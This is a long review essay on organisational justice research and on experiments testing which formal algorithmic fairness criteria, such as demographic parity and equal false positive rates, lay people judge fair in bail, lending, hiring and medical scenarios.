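People react less badly to an unfavourable outcome when they think the procedure was fair. Psychologists call this the fair process effect, though some use the name for the simpler finding that people think a procedure is fairer when they can voice their views.

In a 1993 experiment that Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, Jerald Greenberg varied whether participants' pay for a clerical task was proportional to their performance, whether the method for judging that performance was valid, and whether the experimenter treated them with sensitivity. He then measured how much money they stole. They stole the most when unfair pay was combined with an invalid method or insensitive treatment.

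The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994) reports three studies of layoffs, covering people who had lost their jobs, colleagues who had kept theirs, and employees who knew they would soon have to leave. In all three groups, people who thought the procedure was unfair reacted worse the more negative the outcome was, while the outcome made no difference to the reactions of people who thought the procedure was relatively fair.

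Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose employees rate their employer out of 7. After a fair procedure, they give it 6 if the outcome was good and 5 if it was bad. After an unfair procedure, they give it 5 if the outcome was good and 2 if it was bad. A bad outcome therefore lowers the rating by one point when the procedure was fair and by three points when it was unfair.

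Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 independent samples and found that this pattern was the usual one. The samples came from studies of arbitration hearings, pay freezes and a smoking ban, among others, and included a survey of 1,100 employees at an American bank. Most were from the United States, but the pattern also appeared in German, Dutch and Hong Kong samples. Because the reactions studied varied so much, from theft to trust in management, Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against pooling the results in a meta-analysis. Their review gives good evidence of the effect's direction but little evidence of its size. They also treated fair and favourable outcomes as nearly the same thing because both produced the same pattern.

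The one known exception is a much smaller group of studies in which people evaluated themselves, which Brockner discusses in *High procedural fairness*. The interaction takes a different form in these studies. One plausible reason is that a candidate who loses a fair contest has nobody else to blame, so she learns more about her own ability from the result.

Researchers disagree about why procedures matter to people. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) review three explanations. On the instrumental account, people want a fair procedure because they expect it to bring them better outcomes in the long run. On the relational account, a fair procedure shows people that the group values them. On the moral account, people care about fairness for its own sake. The difference matters for evaluation because if people value a hearing only for improving their chances, a hearing that never changes the decision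 is worthless to them, but on the relational account it might still raise their fairness ratings.

The redundancy studies raise a problem for using fairness ratings to compare outcomes. If the ratings behave like the reactions in those studies, a panel that approves of a procedure may barely distinguish a model with mild consequences from one with severe consequences. The panel would then fail the test of separating systems that meet different criteria in precisely the cases where the builders had designed the procedure well.

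### Why the order of information matters

People rarely have all the information they need to judge a decision. An employee may know her own pay rise but not her colleagues', or the result of an appraisal but not how her manager reached it. According to fairness heuristic theory, people deal with this by forming a quick impression from whatever fairness information they have and using that impression to interpret the rest.

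Van den Bos and colleagues (1997) tested the theory in *Procedural and Distributive Justice* with two experiments, one using written scenarios and the other a laboratory task. In each, they varied whether the procedure was accurate, whether the outcome was favourable, and whether participants learned about the procedure or the outcome first. Whichever participants learned about first had the stronger effect on their fairness judgments.

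This helps to explain the fair process effect, since employees often see how a decision is made before they know the result. Other experiments by van den Bos and colleagues suggest that people rely on the procedure most when they are unsure whether they can trust the person in charge. Many people are similarly unsure when an unfamiliar algorithm makes the decision.

The finding suggests that fairness judgments may be unstable as an evaluation target. A panel that reads how a lending model works and then sees its error rates may rate it differently from a panel that reads the same material in the opposite order, even though neither has made a mistake. Using the same order for every panel makes scores comparable but leaves them dependent on an arbitrary choice. Randomising the order would let an evaluator measure the size of the effect, but not determine which order gives the better answer.

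### Colquitt's scale

By the end of the 1990s, the field had many questionnaires but no standard one. A psychologist quoted in *Finding the Fairness Formula*, an article in the magazine *Notre Dame Business*, calls this a "toothbrush problem" because everyone used their own and nobody wanted anyone else's. One questionnaire on "procedural justice" might cover only voice, another only Leventhal's rules, and a third both of these and politeness, so their results were hard to compare.

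In 2001, Jason Colquitt published a common scale that measured four dimensions of fairness: distributive, procedural, interpersonal and informational. He took its content from the works that had introduced these ideas, including those of Thibaut and Walker, Leventhal, and Bies and Moag, then tested it at a university and in a workplace.

The main test was a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether answers cluster as a theory predicts. If respect and explanation are separate dimensions, answers to questions about respect should correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to questions about explanation. If employees had only a general feeling that their workplace was fair or unfair, a single cluster would describe their answers well enough. Colquitt found that four clusters fitted best. The four dimensions also predicted different outcomes, which is a reason to keep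 them separate even though they are related.

Other researchers have since repeated parts of this work. *Test of the Construct and Criteria Validity of a German Measure* reports a successful translation of the scale, first tested on 227 employees from different companies. Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2014), in *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, used the scale in the public sector and also found support for the four dimensions, but the questions about voice showed signs of forming a fifth dimension. So even a carefully tested scale can average together things that people judge separately.

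The scale shows that perceived fairness is measurable, because the answers have a structure that recurs in different places. But it produces four scores and no rule for weighting them. If a new appraisal system raises the informational score and lowers the distributive one, an employer cannot tell from the scale whether the new system is fairer than the old one.

### What perceived fairness predicts

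Two meta-analyses give the best overall picture. In one, published in 2001, Colquitt and colleagues combined 183 studies that had appeared since 1975. They report results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. By convention, 0.1 is weak, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 strong.

Process control alone accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in how fair people thought a procedure was. Adding Leventhal's rules raised this to 47 per cent, and adding respect and explanation raised it to 53 per cent. The later theories therefore improved on the idea that only process control matters, and Leventhal's rules improved on it most.

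The perceived fairness of the outcome was also a strong predictor, and alone accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in how fair people found the procedure. Fair procedures may produce fairer outcomes, but people also tend to think better of a procedure that gave them what they wanted. Either way, an evaluator who asks people about a model's procedure will partly be measuring their opinions of its results.

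The correlation between distributive and procedural fairness also depends on how researchers measure procedural fairness. It was only 0.27 when they measured it by process control, but 0.63 when they used questionnaires that combined voice, Leventhal's rules and treatment. An evaluator's choice of questionnaire could therefore make the two kinds of fairness look weakly or strongly related.

In the 2001 data, distributive fairness had the largest separate effect on only two of 11 measures: satisfaction with the outcome and withdrawal from the job, such as absence or resignation. Leventhal had expected outcomes to dominate people's overall reactions. Folger and Konovsky's earlier survey, *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions* (1989), similarly found that the fairness of the amount mattered more for employees' satisfaction with their pay rise, while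 the fairness of the procedure mattered more for their commitment to the organisation.

A later and much larger meta-analysis, *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013), combined 493 independent samples and found the following correlations.

| | Distributive | Procedural | Interpersonal | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, commitment and similar attitudes (average) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
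| Voluntary helpful behaviour at work | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Performance of the job itself | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harmful behaviour, such as theft or sabotage | −0.22 | −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.23 |

Perceived fairness correlates strongly with employees' opinions of their employer, but much less with their behaviour. Its correlation with job performance is 0.19, which means it accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in performance. A 2001 estimate for procedural fairness, based on less evidence, was 0.30.

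The results fit the idea that employees reciprocate fair treatment. Trust, commitment and good relations with a supervisor statistically explained the link between fairness and helpful behaviour, but not the link between fairness and harmful behaviour. Many of the studies behind these figures are surveys, however, and a correlation in a survey doesn't show which factor caused the other. People who already trust their manager may be more inclined to see the manager's decisions as fair. Experiments such as Greenberg's are better evidence of cause, as is a study in which training supervisors in procedural justice increased voluntary helpful behaviour among employees.

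These findings give employers a good reason to care about perceived fairness, but they are a weaker reason to let strangers score a model. The 2013 meta-analysis excluded studies of how fairly someone else was treated, so it describes people judging decisions about themselves. A member of the public who rates a risk score for defendants she will never meet has no relationship with the court to protect and no outcome of her own to resent. That may make her judgment less selfish, but the correlations in the table do not show that it would predict anything.

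### What the research was never meant to establish

Organisational justice researchers do not claim that employees' judgments are correct. Colquitt and colleagues write that the field treats justice as "socially constructed", meaning that an act counts as just if most people perceive it as just. Brockner and Wiesenfeld likewise say that they study the causes and consequences of perceptions, not any objective definition of justice. This is a sensible way to study why people resign or steal, but it cannot show whether a pay system that employees consider fair is actually fair.

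A company could pay women less than men for the same work and keep all salaries secret, yet have polite managers, explain its pay bands clearly and hear every appeal. The women might well rate it highly on all four dimensions of fairness, because they cannot compare their pay with the men's to judge equity. Anyone with access to the payroll could quickly find the gap.

Greenberg's experiment shows the same problem. Among participants who were paid unfairly, those who met a considerate experimenter stole less, although their pay was no fairer. An employer who wanted less theft could reasonably conclude that courtesy is cheaper than a pay rise. But if the aim is to evaluate the pay, participants' reactions fail the test that a score should not rise when the decisions stay the same.

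### How the formal criteria compare with these principles

In *Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) compared five formal criteria with the principles of organisational justice. The criteria were demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds, fairness through unawareness (leaving attributes such as sex and race out of the model) and accuracy parity (making correct predictions equally often in each group). The article is conceptual and had no participants, so its ratings are predictions about how people would react.

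| | Unawareness | Demographic parity and accuracy parity | Equal opportunity and equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair outcomes | Low | Moderate | Higher |
| Consistency | High | High | High |
| Accuracy | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Ethicality | Low | High | High |
| Representativeness | Low | High | Moderate |
| Bias suppression | Low | Moderate | High |
| Correctability | Low | Low | Low |

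The top row is the most convincing. Unawareness does poorly because other information can stand in for the missing attribute. Morse and colleagues give the example of Amazon's abandoned recruitment model, which was trained on past applications, mostly from men, and learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges. Accuracy parity has a different weakness. If an employer turns down 95 per cent of applicants in every group, a model that predicts rejection for everyone satisfies accuracy parity, because it is right 95 per cent of the time in each group.

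The remaining criteria correspond roughly to Deutsch's rules. Demographic parity resembles equality, because each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. Equal opportunity and equalised odds resemble equity, because they depend on whether people qualify. Morse and colleagues do not match any criterion with need, but equal opportunity could express it if the model predicted who needed help. The criterion would then require that people in need have the same chance of getting help whatever their group.

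The resemblance has limits, because Adams's theory is about individuals and these criteria are about groups. Suppose a bank approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay in each of two groups. The bank satisfies equal opportunity, but a rejected applicant who would have repaid just as reliably as her approved neighbour still has a clear complaint under equity theory.

The ratings for procedure are harder to accept. Morse and colleagues rate all five criteria high on consistency because computers apply rules uniformly. Yet equalised odds can require a different cutoff for each group, which an applicant might reasonably call inconsistent. They also rate demographic parity high on representativeness because it gives each group the same rate of success. But Leventhal's rule is about whether the groups' views influenced the decision, and a bank can equalise its approval rates without consulting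 those groups.

They advise managers to use each criterion where people will appreciate its strengths, for example demographic parity when a company wants to hire more people from minority groups, and to explain the choice to candidates. This advice also raises a difficulty for evaluation, because the explanation could raise fairness ratings without changing who gets hired.

The comparison leaves out calibration and predictive parity. They are probably closest to accuracy among Leventhal's rules, since they require the evidence behind a decision to be equally reliable for each group. But a calibrated score can still contain mistakes about particular people, and an applicant with a muddled credit file wants the bank to correct those mistakes.

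Correctability is low throughout the table, and Morse and colleagues set voice aside as outside Leventhal's theory. Both gaps arise because the group criteria use only predictions, outcomes and group membership. Imagine two courts that use the same risk score and detain the same people. One lets defendants dispute the facts behind their scores, explains its decisions and treats everyone with respect, but no challenge succeeds that year. The other announces its decisions with no explanation or chance to respond. Their four-cell tables are identical, so every criterion calculated from them gives the two courts the same result. Individual fairness does not distinguish them either, because it compares people's chances of each decision, not how the court reached it.

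Most research on design also emphasises distributive fairness. Robert and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on designing fair AI for organisations and found that 18 dealt with it. Machine-learning researchers sometimes write about procedural fairness, but they may mean something narrower. In *Explanation Difference*, Germino, Zhao and colleagues use the term for how a model arrives at its predictions, and worry that a model might apply different standards to different groups. That is close to Leventhal's rule of consistency, which a model could satisfy completely while still leaving people with no way to object.

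A court could count some of what is missing by recording how many defendants in each group challenged their scores, how many succeeded and how long they waited. An auditor could then treat the right to appeal as one more thing the court distributes and compare the groups as usual. Respect is harder to count, because the court would record that a defendant won her appeal but not that the judge humiliated her.

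## Experiments that match people's judgments to a formal criterion

The formal criteria leave out much of what people care about at work, but the public might still prefer one criterion over the others. Researchers have tested this by showing people the decisions of imaginary models and working out which criterion best fits their answers. The best-known experiment found strong support for demographic parity. In other experiments, on loans, bail, scholarships and job interviews, participants preferred different criteria.

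### How one experiment arrived at demographic parity

Srivastava and colleagues predicted that people would want equal false positive or false negative rates across groups when a model predicts crime, and equal accuracy across groups when it predicts disease. To test this, they collected answers from 100 people about a crime scenario and 100 about a skin cancer scenario, recruiting through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The results did not match their prediction.

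As described earlier, participants saw two algorithms' predictions for ten imaginary people, along with the true outcomes. Colours marked each person's race and sex, and the algorithms were always equally accurate overall. Participants said which algorithm was "more discriminatory" and gave a reason for each choice.

A made-up question shows how a person's answer can reveal a criterion. Suppose five of the ten people are black and five are white. Three of the black people and one of the white people reoffend, and each algorithm makes two mistakes.

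| | Black people flagged | White people flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 2 of 5 (both reoffend) | 2 of 5 (one reoffends) | 1 of 3 black, 0 of 1 white |
| Algorithm 2 | 4 of 5 (three reoffend) | 2 of 5 (one reoffends) | None |

Someone who judges by demographic parity will call Algorithm 2 more discriminatory, because it flags black people twice as often as white people. Someone who judges by false negative rates will say Algorithm 1 is, because it misses a third of the black reoffenders and none of the white ones. Equal accuracy doesn't distinguish the algorithms, since both are right about four people in each group.

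A computer program inferred each participant's criterion from a series of such answers. It considered four candidates: demographic parity, equal accuracy, predictive parity and equal false negative rates. It gave each a probability of 25 per cent at the start and revised these after every answer by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a criterion ∝ old probability × chance that a follower of the criterion would give this answer,

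where ∝ means "is proportional to". The program assumed that followers of a criterion usually pick the algorithm that is more unequal by that criterion, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. Suppose followers of demographic parity would give a certain answer 70 per cent of the time, and followers of the other three criteria 30 per cent of the time. One such answer raises the probability of demographic parity from 25 to 44 per cent, a second raises it to 64 per cent and a third to 81 per cent.

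The program chose each question from 9,262 possibilities to help separate the criteria that were still plausible. In simulations, about 20 questions chosen this way identified a criterion, while questions in random order took at least 600. Srivastava and colleagues counted a participant as matched to a criterion if its final probability was above 80 per cent. The first two rows of the table give the main results, and the last two come from a later version without demographic parity.

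| | Demographic parity | Equal accuracy | Predictive parity | Equal false negative rates | Equal false positive rates | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 80% | 0% | 2% | 4% | Not an option | 14% |
| Skin cancer | 73% | 3% | 0% | 0% | Not an option | 24% |
| Crime, second version | Not an option | 0% | 0% | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| Skin cancer, second version | Not an option | 28% | 2% | 0% | 18% | 52% |

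### How well the result survived its checks

Random clicking does not explain the main result. When the researchers simulated participants who answered at random, the program seldom matched them to demographic parity. The sample was also unusually liberal (74 per cent, compared with 33 per cent of Americans), but this seems to have made little difference, since 80 per cent of liberals and 74 per cent of conservatives matched demographic parity in the crime scenario.

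A match, however, means only that demographic parity explained a person's answers much better than the three other criteria tested. It could do so and still explain those answers just moderately well. The experiment also did not test equality of false positive rates, which was central to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS and part of the researchers' own prediction.

In the second version, with 50 participants per scenario, Srivastava and colleagues removed demographic parity and added two criteria: equal false positive rates and one about the reliability of negative predictions, which matched no participant's judgments. About half the participants now matched none of the criteria. The researchers took this as support for their original finding, and it does suggest that many people were following something the remaining criteria could not capture. But this version did not compare demographic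 parity with equal false positive rates, which became the most common match in the crime scenario.

In another check, Srivastava and colleagues removed the effort of counting by giving a smaller group an interface that calculated each algorithm's disparities and listed them in a menu. In the crime scenario, 17 of 20 participants still matched demographic parity, but in the cancer scenario only 9 of 20 did. The researchers describe both results as a majority, which is true only of the first. With 20 people, a result of 9 is compatible with true support of about 26 to 66 per cent, so support in the cancer scenario probably fell below the original 73 per cent.

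The participants' reasons suggest that many of them were judging the pattern of predictions. One participant whose judgments matched demographic parity, for example, complained that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", without saying whether the predictions were right.

### Bail decisions with the trade-off spelled out

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers to imagine a city choosing a model to decide who gets bail. The models predicted whether defendants would turn up for trial. Bar charts showed how each model treated black and white defendants, so participants did not have to do the counting themselves.

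The researchers used four properties: accuracy, the false positive rate (the share of reliable defendants whom the model denied bail), the share of defendants who got bail (which demographic parity would equalise), and whether the model used race. Each participant saw two of these properties. One model equalised one of the two between black and white defendants and left a gap in the other, while a second model did the reverse. The researchers also varied whether the gap hurt black or white defendants.

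Participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, by 57 to 18 per cent when black defendants were worse off and by 54 to 15 per cent when white defendants were. The rest were unsure. Participants also preferred equal false positive rates to demographic parity, by 47 to 16 per cent, when white defendants were worse off, but had no clear preference when black defendants were. In nine of the twelve conditions, neither option had a statistically significant lead, and at least 24 per cent of participants favoured each.

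The choice of numbers weakens the result on accuracy. The model with equal false positive rates was right about 79 per cent of one group and 53 per cent of the other, an average of 66 per cent if the groups are the same size. The model with equal accuracy was right about 61 per cent of both groups. The two models had almost the same average false positive rate, about 35 per cent. A participant who cared only about avoiding mistakes might have picked the model with equal false positive rates. The comparison with demographic parity does not have this problem, because the average chance of bail was 53 per cent under both models.

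The comparison with demographic parity is therefore more useful, and its result goes against that of Srivastava and colleagues. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the earlier study's display was responsible. With ten small pictures, it is easy to see how many people in each group an algorithm flags. To compare error rates, a participant has to find the people without the outcome, count the mistakes among them and divide. Harrison and colleagues also object that the earlier questions did not have to involve a trade-off, but this objection is weaker because the program searched for questions on which the criteria disagreed.

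### Decisions where people can see merit

People favor demographic parity less when they know who is qualified. In *Human perceptions of fairness*, Sengewald, Schlichter and colleagues (2023) surveyed 258 people about an algorithm that invited applicants to job interviews. Participants rated demographic parity less fair than a criterion that considered whether the invited people were eligible.

Suppose, for example, that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women are eligible. An employer who invites 30 people from each group satisfies demographic parity, but invites at least ten ineligible women and leaves out at least ten eligible men.

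The preference for merit was even clearer for scholarships. In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) showed 480 people the grades of eight students from two groups and then a ranking that awarded $8,000 to the first student, $7,000 to the second and so on down to $1,000. Participants rated each ranking from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (completely fair). They learned that a committee had produced the rankings, so the results do not depend on attitudes to algorithms.

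The rankings scored well or badly on two metrics that extend demographic parity to ordered lists. One metric, NDKL, measures whether each group has its proportional share of the top place, the top two, the top three and so on, with more weight on the highest places. The other, ARP, measures whether each group is ranked higher equally often across all pairs of students from different groups.

Participants favoured ranking students by grade, regardless of how the ranking scored on the metrics. In one case, all four students in one group had better grades than all four in the other, so ranking by grade gave the first group $26,000 and the second $10,000. This ranking got the worst possible score on both metrics, but participants still tended to see it as fair. They liked ranking by grade best when it also happened to mix the groups evenly.

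Participants preferred rankings that did well on NDKL more often than rankings that did well on the other metric. Alkhathlan and colleagues explain this mainly by the NDKL rankings' tendency to stay closer to the order of grades, so people may not have particularly liked the idea behind NDKL itself. In some comparisons, participants also accepted changes to the order more readily when all grades were between 90 and 100 than when they ranged from 60 to 100. Moving a student with a 93 above one with a 95 is a smaller departure from merit than moving a student with a 65 there.

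Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, examined merit without comparing groups at all. A loan officer had $50,000 for two applicants who had each asked for the full amount and who differed in how reliably they repaid loans. Participants rated three ways to divide the money on a scale from 1 to 9: give everything to the better applicant, split it equally, or split it in proportion to the repayment rates. If the rates are r₁ and r₂, the first applicant's share under the proportional rule is

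r₁ / (r₁ + r₂).

Applicants with repayment rates of 70 and 40 per cent get about $31,800 and $18,200. Each receives about $455 for every percentage point, so the split follows Adams's equity formula with the repayment rate as the input.

In a first study of 200 people, participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one for all four pairs of repayment rates. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate when the rates were 55 and 50 per cent or 70 and 40 per cent, but not when they were 90 and 10 or 100 and 20. In a second study, 1,800 people saw the applicants' race as well, and the proportional split again received the most support.

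Saxena and colleagues call the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", but it has little to do with calibration between groups. A bank could split money this way while its estimates of repayment were much less reliable for one group than for the other. The proportional split always lies between the two alternatives, so people who simply like compromises would also have chosen it.

### Choosing how to measure a gap

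In the experiments so far, people judged decisions or models, whereas Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) asked people to choose the criterion itself. Their laboratory experiment at the University of Zurich had 109 participants with a background in science or engineering. It described an agency that offers job coaching to unemployed people it predicts will find work afterwards. Participants saw complete four-cell tables for black and white jobseekers, then chose one of four ways to compare the two groups.

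Of the 54 participants who received no further guidance, 19 chose equal accuracy, 17 chose equal opportunity and 14 chose demographic parity. The remaining four chose to compare the share of all jobseekers who got a place and then found work. Of the four criteria, this is the closest to comparing how much each group benefited.

The other 55 participants answered two questions that determined their criterion. The first was who benefits: everyone with a place, only those who find work through it, or everyone whose outcome the agency predicts correctly. The second was whether the comparison should cover all jobseekers or only those who would find work with coaching. Their answers matched 31 participants to equal opportunity, ten to the comparison of benefits, eight to demographic parity and six to equal accuracy.

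Kandul and colleagues conclude that guidance changes which criterion people choose, and the two sets of choices differ by more than chance would explain. But much of the change comes from the questionnaire's design. Anyone who limited the comparison to people who would find work was led to equal opportunity, whatever they had said about benefits. Random answers would therefore lead to equal opportunity half the time, and the actual figure was 56 per cent.

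Participants then calculated the gap between the groups on their chosen criterion and rated from 1 to 7 the agency's decisions, which were the same for every participant.

| Criterion chosen | Gap between white and black jobseekers | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 5 points | 4.2 |
| Equal opportunity | 9 points | 3.4 |
| Demographic parity | 21 points | 3.0 |
| Share who got a place and found work | 23 points | 2.5 |

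The published rates used to calculate the gaps for equal opportunity and demographic parity are inconsistent with each other, but correcting either one doesn't change the order of the four gaps. People who chose different criteria may also have already differed in other ways. Even so, ratings fell steadily as the gap grew, and in a statistical analysis the size of the gap predicted the ratings but the choice of criterion did not. An agency could improve its score without changing its decisions by steering its raters towards equal accuracy.

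### Cancer detection when one group is harder to predict

Tong and colleagues varied what participants knew about the groups. Each question could state how accurate a cancer model was when trained and tested on one racial group alone, and could also state how much training data each group had. Participants then rated the three options described earlier: equal accuracy at the level of the better separate model, equal accuracy at the average, and unequal accuracy that kept the difference.

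Participants preferred equal accuracy until they learned that the groups differed. When the separate models differed by ten points in accuracy, for example 95 and 85 per cent, the option that kept the difference had the highest average rating. Its lead was statistically significant over equal accuracy at the average level, but less certain over equal accuracy at the higher level.

This preference is strange if fairness is about how well the model serves patients. Equal accuracy at the higher level here means 95 per cent for both groups, so one group gains ten percentage points and the other loses nothing. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models as a reference point and judged any departure from it. Some may also have doubted that a combined model could achieve 95 per cent for both groups, although they were told to assume it could.

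This unrepresentative sample also shrank from 380 people to 85, because 186 did not finish the survey and the researchers excluded another 109 for reasons such as answering too quickly or giving different answers to repeated questions. Most of those who remained rated their own knowledge of machine learning as above average. The check on repeated questions removed careless participants, but it also removed anyone whose opinions were unstable, so the survey cannot show whether lay judgments are stable.

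### The seven experiments compared

The experiments differ in almost every part of their design, as the table shows.

| Study | Question asked | Information shown | Options | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Which algorithm is more discriminatory? | Ten people's race, sex, true outcomes and predictions | Two equally accurate algorithms; four candidate criteria | Demographic parity |
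| Saxena and colleagues | How fair is each way of dividing a loan? | Two applicants' repayment rates, sometimes with race | All to one, equal split, proportional split | Proportional split |
| Harrison and colleagues | Which bail model would you choose? | Bar charts of two properties by race | Pairs drawn from four properties | Equal false positive rates over equal accuracy; mostly no clear winner |
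| Sengewald and colleagues | How fair are the interview invitations? | An algorithm's invitations to job applicants | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds | A criterion that considers eligibility |
| Alkhathlan and colleagues | How fair is this scholarship ranking? | Grades, groups and awards | Seven rankings, scored on two parity metrics | Order of grades |
| Kandul and colleagues | Which comparison is most appropriate? | Full four-cell tables for two groups | Four criteria | None without guidance; equal opportunity with it |
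| Tong and colleagues | How fair is each cancer model? | Accuracy of separate models, amount of training data | Equal at the higher level, equal at the average, unequal | Equal accuracy, until participants saw a gap |

Demographic parity best matched people's judgments only in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues. The other experiments were not replications of it, so they don't show that its result is wrong. The experiments also differed in setting and sample, so comparing them can suggest reasons for the disagreement but cannot isolate a cause.

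### Why the winners differ

Wording is the most obvious possible explanation. Srivastava and colleagues asked about discrimination, which people may take to mean whether an algorithm treats groups alike. Harrison and colleagues asked separately about fairness and bias, and 39 per cent of their participants rated at least one model as having little or no bias but not being very fair. One participant thought that wrongly denying bail to 35 per cent of each group was unbiased because the groups were equal, but that the error rate was still high.

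Wording cannot explain every result, however. When the bail model that satisfied demographic parity had a higher false positive rate for black defendants, 69 per cent of participants called it mostly or completely biased. It was the only one of the 24 models that participants clearly tended to see as biased. If words such as "biased" and "discriminatory" led people to judge by demographic parity, this model should have seemed unbiased.

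The way researchers display outcomes and qualifications probably matters more. In the cancer scenario, support for demographic parity dropped once the interface did the calculations, which fits the idea that some people had chosen what was easiest to count. But support did not drop in the crime scenario, so ease of counting is at most part of the explanation.

The meaning of the labels may also matter. Participants in the crime scenario could see who later reoffended, but most of their choices did not depend on it. Participants who judged scholarships cared a great deal about grades. A student has already earned their grades and the committee knows them, whereas a judge does not know whether a defendant will reoffend. People may think that decision-makers are obliged to recognize past merit but not to account for outcomes they cannot yet know. None of the experiments tested this directly.

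Because Srivastava and colleagues kept overall accuracy equal, participants could choose demographic parity without giving up any accuracy. A real court would usually have to accept more mistakes to achieve it when base rates differ between groups. The researchers tested accuracy separately by asking people to choose between three algorithms. One was right 99 per cent of the time for men and 89 per cent for women, one 92 and 90 per cent, and one 86 per cent for both. More people chose the most accurate algorithm for predicting skin cancer than for predicting flu symptoms, and for decisions about prison sentences than for decisions about bail.

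This suggests that support for equality depends on what people must give up for it. But the equal algorithm was worse for both women and men than either of the others, so someone who rejected it might still have accepted a small loss for men in return for a real gain for women.

Missing options affected the results too. *EARN Fairness* (2024) reports which criteria participants preferred for credit decisions when choosing from a longer list. Among ten of those participants, five put counterfactual fairness first, two of them jointly with consistency, which means treating similar people similarly. Three chose conditional statistical parity, which applies demographic parity only among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Demographic parity itself appeared once, in third place. Ten people are too few to show what the public wants, but their choices show that a criterion can come first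 largely because participants had few others to choose from.

Harrison and colleagues also gave participants the option of letting a human judge decide. Among participants who compared equal false positive rates with equal accuracy, 66 per cent preferred the judge to either model when black defendants were worse off, and 81 per cent did when white defendants were. An evaluation that only asks people to compare models may therefore favour a model that most of them would rather not use.

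People also judge an accuracy gap between groups by what they think caused it. Tong and colleagues found that participants showed no clear preference between keeping and closing the gap when the more accurate group also had more training data. Participants were more willing to keep the gap when the more accurate group had less data, so that extra data could not explain its advantage. They seem to have distinguished between a group that is harder to predict and one that developers had neglected.

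Race may affect judgments in a similar way, because it brings people's beliefs about history into the decision. Participants in the second loan study rated giving all the money to a much better applicant as fairer than an equal split only when that applicant was black. Alkhathlan and colleagues found that 92 per cent of participants approved of one ranking when it favoured black students and 70 per cent when it favoured white students. Most of the criteria in these experiments ignore which group is ahead, so they can't fully describe the judgments of people who care about that.

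Missing options and information about merit have the best support as explanations, because changing either one shifts the results in the expected direction. Lay judgments can distinguish between systems that meet different criteria, as an evaluation target must, but which system people judge fairer therefore depends heavily on choices the evaluator makes before anyone answers.

### Whether anyone faced the full conflict

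The proofs of conflict show that when groups have different base rates, no imperfect model can equalise the reliability of flags, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. None of the seven experiments presented participants with this full conflict and asked them which measure to give up.

Harrison and colleagues wanted to recreate the COMPAS dispute, but their bail experiment showed participants the model's overall accuracy rather than the reliability of its scores, which Northpointe had defended. Equal accuracy is compatible with equal false positive rates, even when reliability differs. In the equalised-odds version of groups A and B, for instance, the model classifies 80 per cent of people in each group correctly, but its flags are much less reliable in group B.

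The same example shows a limit of the cancer survey. Tong and colleagues varied accuracy instead of base rates because they thought base rates would confuse people. Participants would have had to realise, for example, that always predicting "no cancer" is highly accurate for a group in which the cancer is rare. Tong and colleagues describe accuracy as a simpler way to convey the same problem of infra-marginality. But groups A and B have very different base rates and equal accuracy, so a difference in accuracy is not a reliable substitute for a difference in base rates.

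Kandul and colleagues did show participants complete tables with different base rates, which gave them enough information to discover the conflict. But participants judged a single set of decisions and only had to say how to measure its fairness, so they could choose equal opportunity without accepting less reliable predictions or more mistakes.

The second version of the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues included all three quantities in the proof. For crime, half the participants' judgments matched equal false positive or false negative rates, and nobody's matched predictive parity. This is the best evidence that lay people would side with ProPublica against Northpointe. However, the other half's judgments matched neither position, and participants only had to say which of two algorithms was more discriminatory, not what they would give up to make it less so.

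In a fuller test using groups A and B, researchers could show participants the versions of the model for group B that satisfy different criteria, explain why no version satisfies every criterion, and ask which one a court should use. Participants would then have to decide whether equal error rates are worth 120 more false flags in group B.

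## Surveys of who agrees and who understands the criteria

A preference for a fairness criterion counts for more if the person who holds it knows what the criterion requires. Some researchers have therefore tested people's understanding before asking for their opinion. Others have studied whether opinions differ between countries, political groups and races, and between people who depend on a decision and people who don't.

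### Testing what people understand

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) presented fairness criteria as rules for a human decision-maker, without mentioning algorithms. Their first survey, of 147 people, used a rule equivalent to demographic parity. Nine questions tested whether participants could apply the rule. One of these tested whether they understood that the rule can prevent a manager from making offers only to the most qualified applicants.

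Participants answered an average of 6.2 of the nine questions correctly. Random guessing would get four right on average, since seven questions had two answer options and two had four.

In the second survey, 349 people each read one of four hiring rules: demographic parity, equalised odds or one of two versions of equal opportunity. The first version requires that equal shares of qualified men and women be denied an offer, and the second that equal shares of unqualified men and women receive one. The first version was the hardest to understand. People who read it scored 11 percentage points lower than those who read demographic parity, after adjusting for education. Several participants wrote that they did not see why a manager would turn down qualified people at all.

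Wording may account for some of this difficulty. If equal shares of qualified men and women miss out on offers, then equal shares also get them, which is a more natural way to state the rule. Saha and colleagues did not test this positive wording.

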